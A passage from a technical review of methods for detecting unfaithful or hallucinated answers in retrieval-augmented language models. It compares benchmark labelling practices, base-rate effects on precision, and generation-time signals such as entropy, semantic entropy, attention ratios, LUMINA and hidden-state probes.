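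Even careful readers disagree about some cases. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection. When they first worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 0.75 for clearly faithful and clearly unfaithful summaries, but it was 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category.

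How questionable and benign cases are counted affects the results. Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as unfaithful and benign additions as faithful, and GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 56.3%. Tamber and colleagues left both groups out and got 62.5% with a prompt from the same earlier study, though they also used a few more articles. The choice also changes how models rank on hallucination. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten when only "unwanted" errors counted, and tied for seventh when questionable and benign cases counted too.

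FaithBench's scores are also low because it selected articles on which five checkers often disagreed. If five checkers split three to two on a summary, at most three can be right, so their average accuracy on it can't exceed 60%. An unfaithful summary that all five passed would not have counted as a disagreement, so this selection can leave out the errors that current checkers are worst at finding. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings apply only to such difficult cases.

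### When a model supplies the labels

Human labels are expensive, so some test sets use a language model's verdicts instead. *RAGBench* (2024) had GPT-4-turbo label the answers, then relabel them up to three times if its verdict on the whole answer conflicted with its verdicts on the sentences. This removes inconsistencies but can miss errors when the verdicts agree.

Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels in TRIVIA+ with a language model's and measured the effect. Their test included a few-shot judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three labelled examples in its prompt.

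| Checker | F1 on the model's labels | F1 on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot judge | 92.9% | 69.2% |
| Judge with an automatically improved prompt | 91.2% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 70.8% | 66.3% |

The few-shot judge scored 24 points higher against another judge's labels than against human labels, although its verdicts were the same. The other judge had much the same instructions, so the 92.9% mostly measures how often two similar judges agree. The fine-tuned checker, which learned from human labels, gained less than 5 points. Judging by the first column alone, the few-shot judge seems far better than the fine-tuned checker, but they are almost equal on human labels.

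In the published results, the labelling model agreed with the human labels on 74.9% of answers and the few-shot judge on 73.8%, while the two agreed with each other on 93.0%. With only two possible verdicts, these figures imply that both were wrong on about 22% of the answers. If their mistakes had been independent, both would have been wrong on less than 7%. Scoring the few-shot judge against the labelling model's labels therefore counted about 85% of the judge's mistakes as correct.

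Random labelling mistakes, by contrast, make a checker look worse. When Chen and colleagues flipped 15% of the human labels at random, the few-shot judge's F1 fell from 69% to 61%. Labelling mistakes can therefore make a checker look better or worse, depending on whether the checker makes the same mistakes.

Human labels are scarcest for tests on newer models. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth with answers from three newer open models, including two from the Qwen 2.5 family, and uses a larger Qwen 2.5 model to label them. Its review found that the labeller's main fault was flagging too much, so a checker that raises the same false alarms would have them counted as correct.

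### Labels that measure agreement with a reference

A label can also measure something other than its name suggests. Suppose a test question is "When did the museum open?", the reference answer is "1987", and a model's answer is "It opened in 1987, in a former railway station". If the part about the station is true, the model's answer is factual, but the reference answer doesn't support all of it. In many tests presented as measures of truth, answers are labelled by comparing them with short references like this one.

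*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) examined 900 answers from three small open models. An annotator labelled each answer as factually correct or not, using outside sources where necessary. A second annotator labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. The researchers then had language models label the same answers, using one prompt to judge whether the reference supported the answer and another to judge whether the answer was factually correct.

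With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 381 of the 499 correct answers (76%) as hallucinations. With the second, it labelled 76 of them (15%) as hallucinations. An entailment model with the reference as its premise rejected 94% of the correct answers. Removing the extra material from a group of answers cut the false positive rate from 53% to 23%, which supports the researchers' explanation that true additions cause many of these errors.

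Claude Opus 4.7 mislabelled only 17% of the correct answers with the first prompt, so two strong models applied the same instruction very differently. Claude's approach is better for this test but could be worse for checking answers against a source, because a judge that accepts true additions will miss many that the source doesn't support. Valjakka and colleagues did not collect human labels of whether the source supports each answer, so their data can't show which model checks faithfulness better.

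The problem also affects methods that use signals from the model while it writes. Several well-known tests of these methods labelled an answer correct if its word overlap with the reference exceeded a threshold, 0.3 in some studies and 0.5 in others. Such rules can penalise long answers for true details, so a method that responds mainly to length could appear to detect hallucinations.

### When errors are rare

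The judge's results on RAGTruth suggest how it would perform in practice. Its precision was 48.2%, its recall 85.6% and its accuracy 80.6%. These figures imply that about 182 of every 1,000 answers are unfaithful. The judge catches 156 of those and wrongly flags 168 of the 818 faithful answers, a false positive rate of 20.5%.

If *p* is the share of unfaithful answers, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

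precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The next table applies this formula to different error rates, assuming *r* and *f* stay the same. Two of the rates come from RAGTruth's question-answering part, where Niu and colleagues found errors in 510 of 989 answers by the smallest Llama 2 model and in 48 of 989 by GPT-4.

| Share of unfaithful answers | Errors caught per 1,000 answers | False alarms per 1,000 answers | Precision |
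|---|---|---|---|
| 51.6% (Llama 2, 7B) | 441 | 99 | 82% |
| 18.2% (RAGTruth test answers) | 156 | 168 | 48% |
| 4.9% (GPT-4) | 42 | 195 | 18% |
| 2% | 17 | 201 | 8% |

If 2% of answers contained errors, a reviewer would have to read 218 flagged answers to find 17 errors, so about 92% of the flags would be false alarms. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall below 1.8%, less than a tenth of its measured value.

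RAGTruth's missing labels make this estimate too pessimistic, because some of the apparent false alarms are probably real errors. Suppose half of them are, and the judge has missed no other unlabelled errors. Its false positive rate would then be about 11% and its recall about 90%. With a 2% error rate, its precision would still be only 14%.

The assumption that *r* and *f* stay constant may also be wrong. A better model may make subtler mistakes, which would lower recall. Its faithful answers might cause fewer false alarms if they are clearer, or more if they paraphrase and infer more. Finding out requires labelled answers from the model in use.

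### The models that wrote the test answers

The main test sets contain answers from models that are now two or more years old.

| Test set | Models that wrote the answers |
|---|---|
| HaluEval | ChatGPT |
| RAGTruth | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral 7B |
| FaithBench | Ten models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 |
| TRIVIA+ | An unnamed large model from 2024, Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B |

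Ding and colleagues labelled more recent summaries, including some by GPT-5, which was released in 2025. None of these human-labelled sets includes answers from a model released in 2026.

When errors are rare, building such a set takes a lot of reading. If a model is unfaithful in 2% of its answers, people would have to read about 10,000 answers to find 200 errors. FaithBench and TRIVIA+ therefore selected answers that were likely to contain errors. This saves work, but the error rate in the set is then a poor estimate of how often the model errs in ordinary use. The selection can also change the kinds of error in the set. TRIVIA+ mostly leaves out answers that closely match the expected wording but get one detail wrong.

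Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, tested 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, as checkers. They inserted errors for the models to find, because natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label. The part of the test closest to source checking uses records of AI agents at work. In some, an agent calls the right tool and then misreports the result, much as an answer can misstate its source. Half of the records contained an inserted error. The best model's accuracy was 72% in English and 65% in Chinese, counting each "uncertain" verdict as half correct.

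Newer checkers therefore still miss errors that conflict with the material they are given, at least in long records of this kind. The models did better on the study's other main task, finding altered facts in encyclopaedia passages and answers to questions, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 84%. But that task tests the checker's knowledge of the world, because it does not get the original passage to compare.

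## Signals read from the model while it writes

A generation signal comes from the computation that produces the text, whereas a post-hoc checker works only with the finished text. A language model writes one token at a time, passing the text so far through a stack of layers for each new token. Each layer updates every token's hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The model uses the last token's hidden state from the final layer to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks the next token according to these probabilities.

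### Token probability and entropy

Suppose a model is given the museum notice and writes "Adult tickets cost €". If it then gives "12" a probability of 0.97, the notice has almost completely determined the price. If it instead gives four prices a probability of 0.25 each, the choice among them is arbitrary, and the price it writes is probably wrong.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, explain the idea with two unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model is likely to give "footballer" a high probability, because its training data often mentioned him. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely. They score a sentence whose *J* tokens have probabilities *p*₁ … *p*ⱼ in three ways:

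- the average of −log *p* over the tokens (perplexity is the exponential of this average);
- the largest −log *p*, which belongs to the least likely token;
- the entropy at each position, *H* = −Σ *p*(*w*) log *p*(*w*), summed over every token *w* that the model could have written there.

The first two signals measure how unlikely the written tokens were, while entropy measures how widely probability was spread across the possible tokens. Four equally likely prices give an entropy of 2 bits. If one price has a probability of 0.97 and another has 0.03, the entropy is about 0.19 bits.

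Manakul and colleagues tested these measures on 1,908 sentences from biographies written by GPT-3, 73% of which contained errors. Scoring each sentence by its average −log *p* gave an area under the precision-recall curve of 83%, and scoring it by its least likely token gave 88%. Random scores would give 73%. GPT-3 wrote the biographies without a source text, so the test covers factual errors rather than departures from a source.

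A weakness of both measures is that they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as about facts. "Adults pay", "Grown-ups pay" and "An adult ticket costs" are all good ways to begin the same answer, so each has a fairly low probability. Training data can also make a claim probable regardless of the source. If most museums in the training data sell tickets online, the model may assign a high probability to the second half of answer C.

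### The first token of an unfaithful span

Uncertainty signals detect the first token of an error better than the later ones. In *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, Snel and Oh (2025) recomputed token scores for the RAGTruth answers written by four open models and compared the marked errors with the rest of the text. Entropy and perplexity had an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first token of an error. For later tokens, every signal they tried was only slightly better than guessing.

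This is probably because each token depends on the ones before it. Once a model has written "and can be booked", "online" is likely to come next, whatever the notice contains. The model was uncertain earlier, when it could have ended the sentence after "€12". Averaging entropy over the whole error hides that early uncertainty. The median error in the study was six to eight tokens long. If the first of seven tokens has an entropy of 2 bits and the other six have 0.2 bits each, the average is only 0.46 bits.

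Part of the effect may arise because marked errors usually begin at a new word or phrase, where a model has more options than in the middle of one. The study compared these errors with faithful tokens of all kinds, rather than with only the first tokens of faithful phrases.

In principle, this finding allows software to intervene before the model finishes writing an error. It could pause at an uncertain token, search the source again or try another continuation. But the signal varied widely between answers, and most tokens are faithful. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of faithful tokens would interrupt a faithful 150-token answer about 15 times.

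### Disagreement among repeated answers

Asking a model the same question several times can separate uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about wording. Its answers should agree on a well-grounded statement and differ on a guess.

SelfCheckGPT works like this:

1. The model writes the answer to be checked.
2. It writes 20 more answers to the same prompt, with random choices of words.
3. A second procedure compares each sentence of the original with each of the 20.
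4. The sentence's score is the average level of disagreement.

In the best version, a language model decides whether each new answer supports the sentence. The sentence's score is the average of these decisions, with "yes" counted as 0 and "no" as 1, so a sentence that 15 of the 20 answers don't support scores 0.75. On the GPT-3 biographies, this version got 93%, against 88% for the best token-probability measure. Replacing the language model with an entailment model gave 92.5% with less computation.

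Manakul and colleagues also tried replacing the 20 answers with the opening paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article, which raised the correlation with human scores for whole biographies from 0.78 to 0.86. The relevant source was more informative than the model's agreement with itself, even though one paragraph can't cover everything in a biography.

Semantic entropy turns the same idea into a measure of entropy over meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and put two of them in the same group if each entails the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" then count as one answer. If *P*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*, the score is

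semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) log *P*(*c*)

Suppose seven of ten answers give the adult price as €12, two give €21 and one gives €14, all in different words. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives 3.3 bits of entropy, the same as if all ten disagreed. Grouping the answers by meaning gives 1.2 bits, and would give 0 if all ten said €12.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over exact wordings. These questions also came without a source. The method can group answers incorrectly when they differ in detail. For example, a model asked when a television service was launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method treated these as different meanings and reported a likely error.

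Farquhar and colleagues claim only that the method detects "confabulations", wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that another attempt may give a different one. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its answers agree and the score is low. This limits the method as a check on faithfulness, because a model that misreads an ambiguous sentence in the source, or always adds the same fact from its training, will do so in most of its attempts.

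### Attention to the source

Attention is the most direct place to look for use of the source. Each layer has several attention heads, and for every new token each head distributes a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the weight on the source with the weight on what the model has already written. If *A*(source) is the average weight per token of the supplied text and *A*(new) is the average per token of the answer so far, a head's lookback ratio is

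*A*(source) / (*A*(source) + *A*(new))

For example, suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on a source of 100 tokens and 40% on the 20 tokens written so far. The averages per token are 0.006 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.02), or about 0.23. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each token yields 1,024 ratios. The method averages each head's ratios over a stretch of text, and a simple classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each head.

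Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on Llama 2's answers to questions, with labels from GPT-4o, then tested it on other answers and on summaries. They also trained a classifier on hidden states for comparison. The table gives AUROC for passages already marked off as faithful or unfaithful, and for fixed windows of eight tokens.

| Classifier | Marked stretches, answers | Marked stretches, summaries | Windows, answers | Windows, summaries |
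|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Hidden states | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

Software that monitors a model while it writes has no marked boundaries to use, so the test with windows is the realistic one. In that test, the detector using hidden states did better on the task it was trained for, while the one using lookback ratios scored higher on a new task, though its 0.66 is still weak.

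The classifier was more useful for choosing between continuations. The model wrote eight versions of the next eight tokens, the software kept the one with the best score, and the process repeated until the summary was complete. The share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct rose from 49% to 59%.

In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace influence more fully, working backwards from each written token through all the layers to the earlier tokens that contributed to it. They similarly found that unfaithful fragments depended more on the model's own earlier text, and faithful ones more on the source. A fine-tuned AlignScore model then classifies each fragment together with the passages it depended on. The method's F1 on RAGTruth was 77% for answers by Llama 2 7B and 82% for the 13B version,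 compared with 68% and 58% for SelfCheckGPT. These figures may not be comparable, because the paper's discussion suggests that the higher ones measure how well the method recognises *correct* answers.

Attention is a limited sign of faithfulness because it shows where a model took information from, but not whether the model reproduced it correctly. For example, a model can attend to "€12" in the source and still write "€21".

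### Source use against parametric knowledge

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this limitation by measuring what the model does with the text it attends to. It gives each token one score for this and another for parametric knowledge.

The source score is the cosine similarity between the hidden state of the token being written and the average final hidden state of the 10% of source tokens to which a head attends most. A low value suggests that the head attended to the wrong part of the source or that later layers lost the information the head retrieved.

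The knowledge score is based on the view that feed-forward networks store much of what a model learned in training. A technique called the logit lens converts a hidden state from the middle of the model into next-token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. ReDeEP applies the logit lens just before and just after a feed-forward network and measures how much the probabilities change. A large change suggests that the network added a lot of stored knowledge.

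In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had a higher average source score on faithful answers than on unfaithful ones, and the later feed-forward networks had higher knowledge scores on unfaithful answers. To test whether these parts affect faithfulness, Sun and colleagues added noise to the heads that copy information and, separately, amplified the later feed-forward networks. Each change reduced the likelihood of faithful answers more than the same change to other parts did. They concluded that the model more often makes errors by losing information after attending to it than by failing to attend to it.

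ReDeEP's final score adds the knowledge scores of selected networks and subtracts the source scores of selected heads. On RAGTruth, its AUROC was 0.73 to 0.82 for three Llama models. The selection is a practical drawback because the best heads and layers differ between models, and finding them requires labelled answers. ReDeEP can also run out of memory on long sources, as it did on TRIVIA+.

### How LUMINA works

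LUMINA (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) keeps the two-part idea but works without labelled examples and without having to choose attention heads or layers. It measures the model's use of the source by changing the source and checking whether the model's predictions also change.

LUMINA measures how much the model uses the source by running it on the answer twice, once after the real source and once after a random document, and comparing the next-token probabilities at each position. After "Adult tickets cost €", the museum notice makes "12" almost certain, while an article about football leaves many prices possible, so the difference is large. After "and can be booked", "online" is probably the most likely next word in both cases, so the difference is small, which suggests that the word did not come from the notice.

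The comparison also takes into account how similar the predicted tokens are. Let *P* be the probabilities with the real source, *Q* those with the random document, and *k*(*u*, *v*) = (1 + cos(*u*, *v*))/2 the similarity of two tokens' embeddings. The source-use score is

*E* = avg *k*(*P*, *P*) + avg *k*(*Q*, *Q*) − 2 avg *k*(*P*, *Q*)

where avg *k*(*P*, *Q*) is the average similarity between a token drawn from *P* and one drawn from *Q*. The score is 0 when the source makes no difference. If the model is certain of token *u* with the real source and certain of token *v* without it, the formula reduces to 1 − cos(*u*, *v*). For two prices whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.9, that is only 0.1, although the source completely changed the prediction. LUMINA may therefore underrate the influence of the source on numbers, for much the same reason that embeddings confuse €12 with €21.

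**Internal knowledge.** LUMINA then measures how late in the layers the prediction settles. The logit lens gives the probability *q*ₗ that layer *l* assigns to the token that is most probable at the end, where its probability is *p*. With *L* layers in total, and *H*ₗ as the entropy of layer *l*'s prediction, the score is

*I* = Σ *l* · (1 − min(*q*ₗ/*p*, 1)) / Σ (*l*/*H*ₗ)

with both sums running from layer 1 to layer *L* − 1. Each layer contributes to the top line according to how far it still is from the final prediction, and later layers count for more. Take a model with five layers. If *q*ₗ/*p* is 0.2, 0.9, 1 and 1 in the first four, the prediction settles early and the top line is 1.0. If the ratios are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, it settles late and the top line is 8.5. The bottom line makes the score higher when the intermediate layers are uncertain.

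Yeh and colleagues interpret late settling as a sign that the model is adding its own knowledge, but later layers may also be processing the source. The "24" in answer D requires a calculation, so it might settle late even though it is faithful.

For each token, LUMINA reduces *I* if the written token was not the most probable one, then calculates a combined score, ½*I* − ½*E*. The average over all tokens is the answer's suspicion score. Scoring an answer of about 150 tokens takes less than a second on a high-end graphics card.

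### Does LUMINA measure what it is meant to?

Yeh and colleagues point out that earlier work tested whether such scores predict errors, but not whether they really measure the use of the source or of internal knowledge. They therefore derived four predictions:

- Source use should be higher in answers written with documents than in those written without.
- Source use should be higher in summaries than in answers to questions.
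- Internal knowledge should play a larger part without documents than with them.
- Internal knowledge should play a larger part in descriptions of data than in summaries.

The score passed all four tests on each of the four models, with *p* below 0.001. This is weaker support than it seems, because the tests used more than 65,000 tokens, and with that many even a small average difference is statistically significant. Passing the tests is also necessary but not sufficient for a measure to be valid. A score that rose with the model's uncertainty might pass the third test as well, since a model without documents has more to guess. The tests concern averages over thousands of tokens, so they can't show that a high score on a particular word means the model took it from memory.

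### LUMINA's results

The table gives AUROC on RAGTruth and, after the slash, on HalluRAG. HalluRAG is a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, with labels that GPT-4o assigned and people verified. It has no answers by Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.45 / 0.25 | 0.71 / – | 0.62 / 0.54 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.70 / 0.91 | 0.77 / 0.78 | 0.71 / – | 0.76 / 0.92 |
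| SelfCheckGPT | 0.48 / 0.47 | 0.45 / 0.77 | 0.53 / – | 0.57 / 0.83 |
| RefChecker | 0.59 / 0.49 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.57 / – | 0.60 / 0.51 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.75 / – | 0.76 / 0.79 |
| LUMINA | 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.74 / – | 0.77 / 0.99 |

LUMINA has the highest score in six of the seven comparisons in this table. Its scores range from 0.74 to 0.86 on RAGTruth and from 0.92 to 0.99 on HalluRAG.

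The HalluRAG figures are very uncertain, however. The precision and recall that Yeh and colleagues report imply only about 79 answers per model, of which 20, 12 and 10 were unfaithful for the three models. With 12 unfaithful answers, an AUROC of 0.92 has a margin of error of roughly 0.1.

Length-normalised entropy measures the model's uncertainty over the whole answer, divided by the answer's length. It requires no second document or hidden states, yet on RAGTruth it came within 0.01 of LUMINA for Mistral and within 0.04 for Llama 3. LUMINA had a larger lead on the two Llama 2 models, at 0.07 and 0.09. LUMINA's formula also includes entropy. When Yeh and colleagues tested the two parts of its internal-knowledge score separately, the entropy part did better than the layer part for all four models.

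How well entropy works is less certain than the table suggests, because results for the simple methods differ between studies. Sun and colleagues reported an AUROC of only 0.59 for length-normalised entropy with Llama 2 7B on RAGTruth, while Yeh and colleagues reported 0.70. Sun and colleagues also report the same figures, to four decimal places, for the 7B and 13B models on four of the simple methods. The two models wrote different answers, so one set of figures was probably copied by mistake.

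**RefChecker's scores are weak, but they depend on which models run it.** It is the only method in the table that checks claims against the source from outside the model that wrote the answer. Yeh and colleagues extracted the claims with a version of Mistral 7B that RefChecker's developers had fine-tuned for the task. They do not name the model that verified the claims, though that model affects accuracy more. RefChecker's best F1 on RAGTruth came from flagging every answer. Earlier, Sun and colleagues got clearly higher AUROCs from RefChecker on the Llama 2 answers, 0.69 and 0.79. The table is therefore poor evidence that generation signals beat post-hoc checkers in general.

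Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 unfaithful answers that LUMINA had missed, and 64% were mostly faithful summaries. Averaging over all the tokens hides a single wrong detail, as it does with similarity scores. Among 50 false alarms, GPT-5 attributed 32% to wrong labels and 24% to poor documents. When the document is poor, a model may rightly reply that it can't answer. That reply makes little use of the source, so it looks unfaithful.

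### Classifiers on hidden states

A different approach is to let a classifier find the signal. A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's hidden state by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of error:

probability = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** and *b* are learned from labelled examples, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Evaluating this formula adds almost nothing to the computation needed to generate the answer.

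Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained such probes to find invented names, dates, citations and similar details. Models wrote long answers to factual questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and marked each detail as supported or not. The researchers also tested a stronger version that trains small additions to the model's layers, known as LoRA adapters, together with the probe. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

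| Method | AUROC | False details caught at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% |
| Entropy | 0.71 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 72% |

**These probes are meant to detect false details, not departures from a source.** The models had no source text to follow, and Obeso and colleagues say they did not try to detect contradictions of supplied text. The labels show only whether a detail is factual, so the probe's score of 0.87 can't be compared with LUMINA's 0.76 on RAGTruth.

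The labels are also noisy. A person who rechecked 50 of them agreed with 84%. When the researchers planted known errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of the errors and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details.

Because the probe scores each token as it appears, software can use the scores to stop an answer midway. In a test on short factual questions, the software replaced the answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet practical.

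Researchers can also train probes on answers labelled for faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues trained SAPLMA, an older hidden-state classifier, on labelled answers and compared it with LUMINA, which uses no labels. On RAGTruth, SAPLMA scored 0.65 and 0.83 for the two Llama 2 models and 0.81 for Mistral. LUMINA did better on both Llama 2 models but worse on Mistral.

It is less clear how much hidden states add to the signals already in the output. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) combined the available output signals into one strong baseline, then added hidden states. This raised AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. Many studies compare a trained probe with a single simple measure such as perplexity, so part of the probe's advantage may come from training rather than the hidden states.

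### What access each signal needs

| Signal | Access to the model | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability of each written token | Almost none |
| Entropy | Probabilities of all possible tokens, or at least the top few | Almost none |
| SelfCheckGPT, semantic entropy | Text alone is enough | 10 to 20 more answers and comparisons between them |
| Lookback Lens | Attention weights | Training a classifier |
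| ReDeEP | Attention weights and hidden states | Choosing heads and layers for each model |
| LUMINA | Token probabilities and hidden states from every layer | Reading the answer twice |
| Hidden-state probe | Hidden states, often from one layer | Training a classifier |

Anyone can measure all of these signals on an open model such as Llama or Mistral. Closed models give less access. GPT-3 returned the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Manakul and colleagues report that ChatGPT returned none in 2023, and neither did GPT-4 at first, although OpenAI later made them available. To work without these probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues devised a version of semantic entropy that only counts how many answers fall into each group. Reading attention weights and hidden states requires access to the model itself. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) note in *Grounding Probes* that nobody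 outside the company can probe a model behind a closed API.

### When another model does the reading

A user can get around these restrictions with a proxy model, an open model that computes the signals from the closed model's answer. This works badly for token probability. When Manakul and colleagues ran LLaMA 30B on biographies written by GPT-3, the average of −log *p* scored 75%, barely above the 73% expected by chance. GPT-3's own probabilities scored 83%. They suggest that each model has its own style, so a proxy can assign a low probability even to an ordinary word. The proxy's entropy did better, at 81%.

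LUMINA depends less on having the model that wrote the answer. Yeh and colleagues tested it with six open models, four of which had written some of the answers, on RAGTruth answers from seven models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Llama 2 7B did at least as well as Llama 3 8B on Llama 3's own answers, and two newer models, Qwen3 4B and a version of Llama 4, did well on answers from all seven. Obeso and colleagues' probes also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

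Rathmayr and colleagues designed their probe for this purpose. A separate model reads the source, question and answer once, and the probe uses the average of that model's hidden states over the answer. Trained on about 15,000 labelled RAGTruth answers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89. That figure pools answers from six models with very different error rates, so it is hard to compare with LUMINA's results for one model at a time. When the researchers asked the same reading models whether the answer was unsupported, and used the probability of "yes" as the score, AUROC was only 0.42 to 0.73. These small models' hidden states evidently contained information about support that their replies did not reflect.

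LUMINA's source-use score is meant to show whether the model that wrote the answer relied on the source. When a proxy model reads the answer instead, the score measures how much the source changes the proxy's predictions. It can still show that the notice gives no reason to expect online booking, but it is no longer evidence of how the answer was produced. With a proxy, the method is a post-hoc checker that uses a model's internal computations.

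## After-the-fact checks and generation signals compared

In principle, a checker should never need a model's internal signals. Whether an answer is faithful depends only on the answer and its source, and a post-hoc checker receives both. A perfect reader could therefore settle every case from the text. If *L* is the correct label, *S* the source, *A* the answer together with its question, and *H* any signal from inside the model, then

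P(*L* | *S*, *A*, *H*) = P(*L* | *S*, *A*)

A real checker loses information when it reduces *S* and *A* to a score *C*, so *H* can still help, because P(*L* | *C*, *H*) may differ from P(*L* | *C*). Suppose a checker that handles numbers poorly gives "€12" and "€21" the same score. If the model that wrote them put nearly all its probability on €12 in the first case, but spread it about evenly across €21 and several alternatives in the second, entropy can distinguish the two answers.

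A model's hidden states at each token depend only on its weights and the text up to that point, so anyone with the weights can recompute these internal signals from the source and the finished answer. The signals add the result of a large computation on the same text, along with traces of what the model learned in training, but they are not extra evidence in the way a second document would be.

The reasons for using generation signals are partly practical. Even good after-the-fact checkers make many mistakes, and they can't start until at least one sentence is finished. A probe on the model's own hidden states is much faster. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 2 7B took 4.3 seconds to write an answer and a probe took 1 to 7 milliseconds to score it.

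Generation signals can also indicate where a statement came from, which the text alone can't show. *CORTEX* (2026), for example, compares a model's internal states with and without the source. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the model used the cited document. Faithfulness in that sense doesn't depend on the text alone, so anyone who accepts their definition has to reject the first step of the argument.

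### A lucky recollection and a careful misreading

Suppose a model learned in training that adult tickets cost €12. The notice gives the same price, but the model writes "€12" from memory. A post-hoc checker correctly passes the answer because the notice supports it. But the model would predict "12" even if the notice were replaced with a random document, so LUMINA's source-use score is close to zero, which makes the answer look suspect. For a user who only wants to know whether the notice supports the price, the low score makes a false alarm more likely.

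The low score shows that the notice made no difference to the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the notice. A model that read the notice carefully would also score low if it would have predicted "12" without it. The score is still a useful warning, because the model may keep writing "€12" after the museum raises its price and updates the notice. A post-hoc checker can catch that error when it happens but can't predict it from today's answer.

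Models often answer from memory when they shouldn't. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models the same question with two versions of a passage, one containing the answer and one with the key information removed or replaced. They told the models to use only the passage and to reply "I don't know" if it didn't contain the answer. All 39 models (some counted twice, with and without a reasoning mode) sometimes gave the correct answer when the passage no longer contained it. Gemma 4 31B answered 23% of the questions it should have declined. Qwen3.6 27B answered 28% without its reasoning mode and 57% with it.

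This test only requires changing the source and running the model again, so it doesn't need internal signals. It measures how a model generally behaves, but can't show whether a particular answer came from memory.

Suppose the source says, "The Harbour Museum charges adults €21. The City Museum charges adults €12." Asked about the City Museum, the model copies €21. Lookback Lens would detect plenty of source use because the model attended to the source, and LUMINA would too because the model would have predicted something else with a random document. If the model makes this mistake with high probability every time, token entropy and semantic entropy are also low.

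A checker that compares "The City Museum charges adults €21" with the source has the information needed to find this error. Such errors also occur naturally, as in the RAGTruth answer about ultrasounds that mixed up the weeks. But a checker can also misread the source, especially a badly formatted table that the model that wrote the answer misread too.

In both cases, comparing the texts can give the right verdict where a source-use score is misleading. Such scores can still work on average if most unfaithful statements come from the model's own knowledge. Two studies have compared them directly with post-hoc checkers.

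### RAGognizer: training the writer and the detector together

Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, attached a small detection network to the middle layer of a language model. For each token the model writes, the network estimates the probability that the token is unsupported. Earlier probes mostly left the language model unchanged, but RAGognizer trains both parts together to minimise

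loss = next-token loss + *λ* × detection loss

with *λ* = 1. The detection loss also changes the language model, through small LoRA adapters, so that its hidden states separate supported from unsupported tokens more clearly. For Llama 2 7B, the AUROC of this separation rose from 0.79 to 0.90.

The training also made the models more faithful. Llama 2 7B's share of unfaithful answers fell from 57% to 13%, partly because it learned to decline questions whose answers weren't in the source. The share for Qwen3 4B, a newer model, fell from 5.6% to 3.6%.

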